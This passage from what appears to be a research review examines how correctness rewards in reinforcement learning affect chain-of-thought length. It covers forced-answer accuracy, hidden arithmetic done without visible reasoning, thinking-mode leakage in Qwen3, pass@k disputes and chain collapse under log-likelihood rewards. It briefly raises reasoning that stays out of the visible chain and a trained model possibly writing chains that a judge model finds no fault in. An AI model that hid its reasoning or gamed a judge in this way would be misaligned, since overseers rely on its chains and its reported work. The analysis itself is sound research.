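Forced accuracy is the better estimate of $d$, because a forced answer has no chain before it. It also depends less on the wording of the prompt. Almost all the models' GSM8K answers were long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when the prompt banned it. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under these two wordings and four others. Unforced short answers on MATH-500 were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

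Forcing an answer also has faults, though. The answer 10 × 3/2 suggests that the model picked the right number but misinterpreted the question, which a few more words might have fixed. Starting a model's reply can also change its accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working on MATH-500, yet it scored 50.7% when forced to answer directly and only 36.2% when asked to.

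Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. When asked to answer GSM8K questions without reasoning, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 11.4% under a rule that required a boxed answer and 40.2% under one that accepted a bare number. The lower figure may be more relevant for predicting the effect of training, since a training program also gives 0 to an answer it can't find.

In the requested answers, a given model was somewhat more likely to write a long answer to questions that other models tended to get wrong when forced to answer without reasoning. Each extra 10 points of difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by about 11% on both mathematics benchmarks. So these models already distinguish easy problems from hard ones to some extent, and reason a little more on the hard ones.

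### Sums with and without the working

Hanna and Corrado estimated the value of a chain by supplying one. They gave eleven models sums such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the "No Thinking" condition, the prompt ended at the equals sign. In the "Thinking" condition, it went on to add the numbers one at a time until only 20018 + 6850 remained. (The paper's text mentions five four-digit numbers in one place and four in another, but the prompt template and the example prompts have five.)

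| Model | No Thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 0.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 0.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.5% | 85.2% |

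The gaps are very large, but they are not exactly $r-d$. In the "No Thinking" condition, the model could still write its own working after the equals sign, so some of the correct answers in that column may come from reasoning. Hanna and Corrado allowed this on purpose because they wanted to know how much reward a model would earn if left to continue from that point.

A bigger problem with the "Thinking" column is that it measures how often a model gets the last addition right when given correct working for the first three, whereas in training a model has to build on its own working, including any mistakes. If the four additions were equally hard and errors were independent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would complete the whole chain correctly about 85% of the time (0.961⁴), still far above its 5.1% without the supplied working. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would do so only about 1.8% of the time (0.365⁴),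 below its 6.8% without the supplied working. The calculation is crude, but it shows how a weak model can benefit greatly from a correct chain and still gain little or nothing from the chain it would write itself.

### Reasoning models with an empty thinking block

The obvious way to get a direct answer from a model with a separate thinking block is to leave the block empty. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a nearly empty block with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning. They began its reply with a block that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and let the model continue.

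The model scored 51.3% with the dummy block and 28.9% with its usual thinking on problems from AMC 2023, a high-school mathematics contest, when limited to 700 tokens. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the dummy block cut the number of tokens by a factor of 3.3 to 3.7 without reducing accuracy.

But after the dummy block, the model still wrote out a solution step by step, so these outputs aren't direct answers. Across the benchmarks it used only 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than usual, whereas a direct answer to a contest problem would be hundreds of times shorter than a long chain. In theorem proving, the required output is a proof, so the model has to write the steps even when the thinking block is empty. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, emptying the block hardly reduced the number of tokens.

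The 700-token comparison also puts ordinary thinking at a disadvantage, because the limit interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it answer immediately. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking was more accurate on a single attempt. Ma and colleagues compared the accuracy of a short, orderly solution with that of a long, exploratory one. This is useful for predicting how far training could shorten a chain, but it doesn't provide an estimate of $d$.

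Other researchers have found that reasoning models sometimes reason even after an empty thinking block. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a study by Zhu and colleagues in which models told to skip thinking sometimes answered directly, sometimes reasoned and then closed the thinking block a second time, and sometimes reasoned without closing it again. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses this tendency by suppressing the thinking block during training and relying on the model to recover the missing steps on harder problems.

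*AdaptThink* (2025) compared ordinary thinking with a mode that closes the thinking block at the first token of the reply. It found that thinking brought notable benefits only on challenging problems, and that skipping it was as good or better on simple ones. The visible reply could still contain reasoning steps, so the finding supports dropping the long exploration on simple problems but doesn't show that the models could have solved them without any steps.

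*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a stricter method, making a model that predicts real-world events answer immediately. The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The gain was even smaller on questions further from the training data. Reasoning seems to add little to forecasting, perhaps because the model has either learned the relevant facts or hasn't.

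### What frontier models solve with no chain

Recent large models can do a surprising amount of arithmetic without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on products of two four-digit numbers and on nested expressions with five to seven operations. They turned reasoning off, showed the models ten example problems with answers but no working and, where the provider allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:". They generated the problems at random, so the models can't have memorized many of the answers. The table shows results for nine of the models.

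| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 31.5% |

The asterisks mark models whose providers don't let users write the start of the reply, so their figures are less certain. GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores call for particular caution because they far exceed GPT-5.2's. Either the newer model is much better at arithmetic within a few forward passes, or it did some working that the researchers' controls missed. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model.

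Even so, a base model like Qwen3.5-397B is right without reasoning far more often than the small GPT-2 models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained from scratch, which had almost no chance of guessing a product. Its accuracy on four-digit multiplication is already so high that a chain of thought can add hardly any.

Ordinary mathematics problems are harder to use for such tests because models may have seen the answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of problems from MATH and past AMC and AIME contests without a chain of thought, and that its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. This strongly suggests memorization and casts doubt on Qwen4-Max's high forced score on MATH-500, whose problems come from MATH. A memorized answer still earns the full correctness reward,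 so training on many familiar problems would weaken the incentive to reason about them.

Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 fairly easy competition problems from less exposed sources. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them without reasoning and 90.6% when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Older and smaller models did much worse without reasoning, with GPT-4.1 solving 20.2% and Claude Haiku 3 solving 9.7%. The prompt also affects accuracy. Stating each problem five times instead of once raised Opus 4.5's accuracy without reasoning to 51.2%.

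In a companion post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt converts such results into a time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. For Opus 4.5 without chain of thought, this was 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling about every nine months. If that pace continued, the best models of late 2026 would reach roughly nine minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, based on a student good enough to qualify for the AIME, so the trend is more trustworthy than the number of minutes.

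Outsiders may soon be unable to extend this series. According to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models.

### Steps, difficulty and size

Direct-answer accuracy falls quickly as a problem needs more steps that depend on one another. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), pretrained models recalled a person's year of birth at least 99.1% of the time when one fact was enough. When they first had to identify another person and then recall that person's year of birth, most did little better than guessing, and only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%.

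Much larger models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, at least when the facts are well known. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* includes a question that Leo Gao posed in January 2023 as a test for future models: what is uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death? Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for years, so this result is weak evidence about two-step problems in general.

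The number of dependent steps may also explain why some models in the arithmetic table are excellent at multiplication and poor at nested expressions. A network can compute many parts of a product side by side and then add them, but it has to work through nested brackets from the inside out, and one forward pass has only so many sequential steps. (Practice during training could equally explain it, since four-digit products are a common exercise.)

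The Mistral 3 models give a rough idea of how size affects accuracy when a model is forced to answer without reasoning. On GSM8K, this accuracy was 24.3% for the model with 9 billion parameters, 29.4% for the one with 14 billion and 56.2% for the one with 675 billion. With reasoning, all three scored between 94% and 97%, so the benefit of reasoning shrank from 70 percentage points in the smallest model to 41 in the largest. The largest model also has a different architecture, which may account for part of the change. Larger models are not always more accurate without reasoning, since Hanna and Corrado's Qwen2.5 models got no better at sums without it as they grew.

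A better base model can gain more from reasoning. Across the 29 open-weight models on MATH-500, the gain from a chain was about one point larger for each extra point of forced accuracy. Weak models lack the skill to use a chain well, so both $r$ and $d$ are low. As models improve, $r$ at first rises faster than $d$. The gap closes only once $r$ nears its ceiling and $d$ keeps rising, as with Mistral 3 on GSM8K.

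### Where training could shorten the chain

These measurements suggest that a correctness reward strongly reinforces reasoning on multi-step problems that are moderately difficult for the model. On Greenblatt's problems, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45 points higher with reasoning than when it answers directly. The reward reinforces reasoning least when a question requires recalling only one fact, when the model has memorized the answers, or when reasoning adds little, as in forecasting and HotpotQA. On such tasks, the reward barely depends on whether the model writes a chain of thought, so a small length penalty or an accident of training could remove it.

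The penalty in the earlier example, which lowers the reward for a reasoned answer by 0.15 more than for a direct one, would affect Qwen4-Max differently on GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, a chain adds about 6 points to forced accuracy, so training should favour direct answers. On MATH-500, the gain of 16.0 points would just outweigh the penalty. Relying on requested answers would put that gain at 2.7 points and wrongly suggest that the model could do without reasoning there.

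When asked for an answer, Qwen4-Max could include as much working as it chose, and it came within 2.7 points of its accuracy with a full chain. If that working is much shorter than the full chain, a length penalty would favour it over both the full chain and the direct answer. Training on problems of this kind is therefore more likely to shorten the reasoning than to remove it.

A high $d$ has an effect only if the model sometimes answers directly during training, which isn't guaranteed. Qwen4-Max answers 90% of GSM8K questions correctly without a chain of thought, but it gave long answers to 76% of the questions even when the prompt asked for only the answer.

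## Reasoning habits inherited from the base model

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that a model writes. This is why, in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, it could make long chains of reasoning more common only after the model had learned to write some. So it matters how readily the base model reasons and in what style: whether it checks its results, abandons failed approaches, and writes prose or code.

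### Checking and backtracking in Qwen and Llama

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the puzzle Countdown. The goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low accuracy, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30, when its responses also became much longer.

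The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its checking and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose. Llama did little of either throughout training. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the behaviours than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked.

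Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviours caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's habits before reinforcement learning. In some versions they fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in others they continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages.

| Llama's preparation | Result of reinforcement learning on Countdown |
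|---|---|
| None | About 30% accuracy |
| Solutions with backtracking and other behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |
| Empty chains, or long chains of placeholder tokens | About 30% to 35% accuracy |
| Web pages rich in the behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Web pages with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

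The placeholder chains were as long as the real ones, so a habit of writing at length was not enough. The model also did not need correct examples, since wrong solutions with the right behaviours worked equally well. The comparison of web pages is particularly convincing because the two sets differed mainly in how often the behaviours appeared. Both had 8.3 million tokens, and a larger Qwen model rewrote both into the same format of question, thought and answer.

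Fine-tuning can also remove a habit. After Qwen was fine-tuned on empty chains of thought, it stopped exploring these behaviours during reinforcement learning. A little fine-tuning on answers without explanations could therefore keep a model's responses short throughout later training, even if longer reasoning would earn more reward.

Training can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful rollouts, which is why Gandhi and colleagues call the initial behaviours a precondition for effective learning. But even a rare behaviour can spread if it helps enough and training continues for long enough. Mistral-Small-24B hardly checked or backtracked at first, yet in *SimpleRL-Zoo* about half of its responses did so after training. Llama's 250 steps, with only four rollouts per prompt, gave rare behaviours little opportunity to spread.

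Training also strengthens some of a model's existing habits and weakens others. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward reasoning. Either of the weakened behaviours survived, however, when the fine-tuning data had paired it with backtracking alone. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" but kept searching for a solution by trying one combination after another.

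### Training that settles on one format

Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics in its pretraining data, so outsiders can't trace the model's habits to their origin. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. Two of the sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions in different styles of code, and the third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers, mostly using PPO.

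Across runs, the model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in a single format. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM within one pass through the training questions. In most runs, the winning format was the one with the highest accuracy before training, as the two-route model predicts.

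In one exception, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but this run settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. The starting shares were similar in both runs, so they can't explain the different outcomes. Perhaps the extra pretraining made one format easier to reinforce than the other, an effect that a model with fixed accuracies leaves out.

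Model size also affected the output format. When the training mix included all three datasets, the small model settled on TinyGSM's code and the large one on ordinary language, although that was the large model's least common format at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the large model was better able to reach correct answers in prose, while the small one depended on simple, predictable code.

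Making the drift penalty ten times stronger preserved some ordinary-language solutions and left final accuracy about the same. Without such a penalty, training can standardize even habits unrelated to correctness. For example, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM gradually came to use one kind of quotation mark for the notes at the top of its code.

All of these formats include working, so the experiments concern how a model reasons, not whether it does. But some formats are wordier than others, so two models trained with the same reward and questions could move towards different response lengths because one settles on terse code and the other on explained steps.

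### Thinking leakage in Qwen3

A model with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode has two sets of reasoning habits in one network. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether training in one mode draws on the habits of the other. They started from the released Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B models, which already reasoned at length in thinking mode, and trained them only in non-thinking mode, where the template inserts an empty thinking block before the model's response.

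The researchers trained the models using GRPO, with five rollouts per problem and a reward that depended only on the final answer. The loss weighted every token equally instead of dividing by response length, as GRPO usually does, so that division can't explain any growth in response length. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

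The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. The smaller models also became more accurate and wrote longer responses.

| Measure in non-thinking mode | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
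| Activation shift | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

Reflection words are words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The think win rate uses the original model, $\pi_0$, to judge how much a response resembles its own thinking. If $p_T$ is the prompt in thinking mode and $p_N$ the prompt in non-thinking mode, the score of a response $y$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_T)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_N)}$$

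A response scores higher if the thinking prompt makes its tokens more probable. The win rate is how often a response scores higher than one of the original model's non-thinking responses, so it starts at 50%.

The activation shift looks inside the network. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on the same text in both modes and took the average difference in its activations at a middle layer, $v$. They then measured the change $\delta$ that training had caused in non-thinking mode on that text. The shift is

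$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means training moved the activations as far in the direction of thinking as switching modes would. The 8B model moved 56% of that distance. The part of the change at right angles to $v$ was about as large as the part along it, so training also changed the activations in ways other than moving them towards thinking mode.

### Enlarging and undoing the change

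A model could come to resemble its thinking mode without that resemblance causing its gain in accuracy. To test this, the researchers first enlarged the change that training had made to the 8B model's weights, without training it further. They replaced the trained weights, $W_0 + \Delta W$, with $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the weights before training and $c$ is above 1.

| Scale $c$ | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Responses with a closing thinking tag |
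|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 19.4% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 50.6% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 40.6% |

The last column is the most revealing. In non-thinking mode, the template has already closed the empty block, so the closing tag is unnecessary, and the reward doesn't depend on it. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 non-thinking responses. The enlarged models wrote a closing tag without an opening one, typically 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. This is hard to explain unless the update had activated the old thinking routine.

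Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. This suggests a ceiling but doesn't establish one, because each setting had only 180 responses, the researchers tried the scales on the same 90 problems, and most responses at the largest scales hit the token limit.

A second test undid part of the change while the trained 8B model was writing. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions in which the original model's activations differed between the two modes. As the trained model generated a response, the original model read the same tokens. At every layer but the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original's and left everything else alone:

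$$h_{\text{trained}} \leftarrow h_{\text{trained}} + QQ^{\mathsf T}(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one token and the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. The original model scored 18.9% and the trained model 41.1%. The replacement lowered the trained model's accuracy to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain. Out of 180 responses, training had added 40 correct ones and the replacement took away 30. Response length fell from 7,000 tokens to 4,200.

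Putting the trained model's values into the original, the reverse exchange, raised the original's accuracy to 30.0%, half of the gain. Two controls suggest that the effect is specific to these directions. Replacing the activations along the eight directions in which they varied most removed only 22% of the gain, and replacing them along eight random directions removed none.

The two prompts differ only in the empty block, so the researchers also looked for the attention heads that attend to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the original 8B model, preventing 5% of the heads from attending to the block moved the activations 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Transplanting the output of one such head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that training caused. Training in non-thinking mode thus seems partly to weaken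 the signal that keeps the model out of thinking mode.

### How a correctness reward reactivates thinking

The reward has no term for thinking mode. But when Zhu and colleagues sampled responses from the original 8B model, correct responses resembled thinking slightly more than wrong responses to the same question. The gap in think win rate was 5.9 percentage points when one of the five rollouts was right and about 2 points otherwise. A difference this small can add up over many updates. A single trial update from these responses shifted the activations slightly towards thinking, and the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group.

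The same pressure that favours reasoning over direct answers here favoured more reasoning over less. The original model already wrote 2,700 tokens per AIME problem in non-thinking mode, so it was not answering directly. Its responses with a little more reflection were right a little more often, and the network was already well trained to produce more of it.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole gain, since a quarter of it remained after the replacement. The researchers also manually pushed the original model's activations towards thinking until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model. Its accuracy reached only 29%, compared with the trained model's 43%, so training must have improved something besides the tendency to reflect. The eight directions may also represent long, careful reasoning in general, in which case any training that lengthened the chain of thought would have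 changed the activations along them.

The study covers only Qwen3 models and mathematics, and the replacement test covers only the 8B version. The results don't carry over directly to a purely pretrained model, which has no separate thinking mode to reactivate. They are more relevant to other models with two modes, though these may not all store the modes in the same way. Developers of such models can't rely on an empty thinking block during training to keep responses short. The 8B model's responses became 2.7 times as long, though they were still less than half as long as in thinking mode.

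### Does training add solutions or make existing ones more likely?

The Qwen3 results fit a broader claim that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities it already has. The usual test of this claim is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ each time, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

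A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts therefore counts as solved 92% of the time at $k=256$.

Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues also took the trained model's responses to two AIME problems and found that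 they were about as probable under the base model as the responses it tends to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the finding agrees with the pass@k curves. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new patterns of reasoning.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions that models became able or unable to solve after training. One of the trained models was ProRL-1.5B-v2, made by long reinforcement learning on a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL and its base model solved the same 2,388 of 3,404 questions. ProRL also solved 48 that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that its base model solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models they examined.

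The same study shows that training can greatly improve a model's first-attempt accuracy without enabling it to solve problems that its base model cannot. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of the problems at the first attempt, while its base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them.

### The reply: right answers from wrong reasoning

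Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one response had both a correct answer and a correct chain of reasoning, as judged by another language model that checked the chain several times.

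On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Under the stricter measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers can improve chains. Suppose that a correct chain leads to a right answer with probability $a$, a faulty one does so with probability $b$, and a share $p$ of the chains are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

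$$\text{correct chain: } (1-p)(a-b), \qquad \text{faulty chain: } -p(a-b)$$

The two-route calculation also applies here, with correct and faulty chains in place of reasoned and direct answers. As long as $a > b$, correct chains become more common. But once every rollout for a question has the right answer, training on that question stops favoring correct chains, even if some chains are still faulty. Late in the researchers' own training run, on questions the model had fully learned to answer, typically only about 70% of the right answers came with a correct chain.

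Luck explains part of the base models' success at large $k$, but probably not all of it. Yue and colleagues had already read the chains for the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the models sometimes solved. The base model produced at least one correct chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of its six. Wen and colleagues checked many more chains, but they used a model with only 8 billion parameters as the judge. They acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write chains in which this judge finds no error. In programming, where guessing hardly ever works, the two groups also got different results with different models. So the outcome depends on the model and the training recipe as well as the scoring method.

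This dispute has limited bearing on response length. Training that samples 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt depends mainly on habits common enough to appear in those groups, so whether the base model can produce a solution in 8,192 attempts matters little. Both sides agree that training makes some successful responses much more frequent, and the losses that Yue, Wu and their colleagues report suggest that others become rarer. If a run has settled on long chains of reasoning, the base model's occasional correct direct answers may nearly disappear.

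Wen and colleagues' objection also implies that problems with easily guessed answers weaken the incentive to reason before answering, much as memorized problems do. If a faulty chain of thought ends in a lucky guess, the model could have made the same guess without it.

### Unusual language on unfamiliar tasks

When the base model has no good way of solving a task, training may also change the language of the chain. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) took three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and trained each on GSM8K, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. They measured how readable the chains were by having other models guess the final answer from part of the chain without seeing the question. Reinforcement learning produced less readable chains than fine-tuning in Llama and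 Gemma, but not in Qwen.

Qwen could already do most of the task before reinforcement learning. It often gave the right answer but then generated further questions, so the grader, which read the last answer, marked it wrong. Counting either answer, Qwen was right about 61% of the time, and it reached 79% after reinforcement learning. Much of what it learned was to stop after answering, which shortened its responses without removing any of the reasoning that led to the answer. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so their gains depended more on finding new ways to solve the problems.

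Sullivan and Koller conclude that odd language is a side effect of this search, since a correctness reward doesn't require the chain to remain readable. The evidence is limited to three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its familiarity with school mathematics. Llama and Gemma models from separate training runs were also worse at following one another's chains than fine-tuned models were, which suggests that each run produced its own habits.

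## Cases in which the reasoning disappears or stops mattering

In some training runs the chain of thought disappears, and in others the model still writes one, but its answer may no longer depend on it. The best-documented disappearance happened under a reward that grades answers more finely than a correctness reward does.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, wanted a reward that also works for proofs and other long answers, which a program can't easily check. Each prompt $x$ in their data came with a reference answer $a^*$. The model writes a chain $z$, and the training program then computes how probable the model finds $a^*$ at that point, without asking it for an answer of its own. The reward is either this probability or its logarithm:

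$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z), \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The plain probability equals the average correctness reward the model would get if it sampled many answers after the same chain of thought and only exact matches counted. Training on it therefore has the same objective as training on a correctness reward, but with less noise.

The logarithm is 0 when the model is certain of the reference answer and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. This makes a great difference for long answers. Before training, the Llama model in the study gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29. At that rate, a 300-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-168}$. If the reward is the plain probability, it is practically zero after any chain, so the model has nothing to learn from. The log-probability is about −387,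 and a chain that raises it to −380 earns a clearly higher reward.

The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose reasoning about a problem gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 half of the time and 0.0001 the other half, while a direct answer always gives it 0.1. Reasoning then has the higher average probability (about 0.45 versus 0.1) but the lower average log-probability (about −4.7 versus −2.3, using natural logarithms).

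| | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| With a chain | 0.45 | −4.66 |
| Direct | 0.10 | −2.30 |

In this invented example, reasoning scores higher with plain probability and answering directly scores higher with log-probability, although the model behaves the same way in both columns.

Because the reward depends on the network itself, its gradient has two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)$$

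The left part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning chain. The right part is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to produce the reference answer after whatever chain it wrote. If the chain is empty, only the supervised part remains.

### Recovery on short answers, collapse on long ones

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The MATH and DeepScaleR datasets contain mathematics problems with short answers, NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general requests with mostly long answers. The table gives the average length of the chain in tokens, including formatting, so an empty chain counts as about 5.

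| Training data | Model | Before training | After, log-probability | After, plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| MATH | Qwen | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| DeepScaleR | Llama | 355 | 437 | 340 |
| DeepScaleR | Qwen | 218 | 533 | 481 |
| NuminaProof | Llama | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| NuminaProof | Qwen | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Alpaca | Llama | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Alpaca | Qwen | 84 | 17 | 17 |

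In mathematics training with the log-probability reward, the reasoning chains shrank early and then grew back. The recovered chains were clearly useful. With greedy decoding, Llama solved 43.3% of the MATH test problems and Qwen 56.8%, compared with 14.4% and 18.3% after supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. Runs with an ordinary correctness reward reached about the same accuracy without the early shortening of the chains.

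On proofs, the chain of thought shrank quickly and did not recover. The final models gave the reference proofs an average log-probability per token of −1.112 (Llama) and −1.017 (Qwen), almost the same as the −1.113 and −1.017 from supervised fine-tuning without a chain of thought. Without the chain, reinforcement learning had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. These figures measure only how well a model predicts the reference proofs, so they don't show whether either method made it better at proving things.

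Training with the plain probability left the chains of thought for proofs intact, but only because the models learned nothing from it and predicted the proofs as poorly as before. Averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens does give a usable signal on long answers, and it cut the chains for proofs to 9 or 10 tokens. The chains can therefore collapse without the logarithm.

### Why short chains earned more at first

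To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems from a dataset, then correlated each chain's length with the reward it would have earned. Within a single problem, longer chains tended to come with a lower log-probability of the reference answer, on both MATH and proofs.

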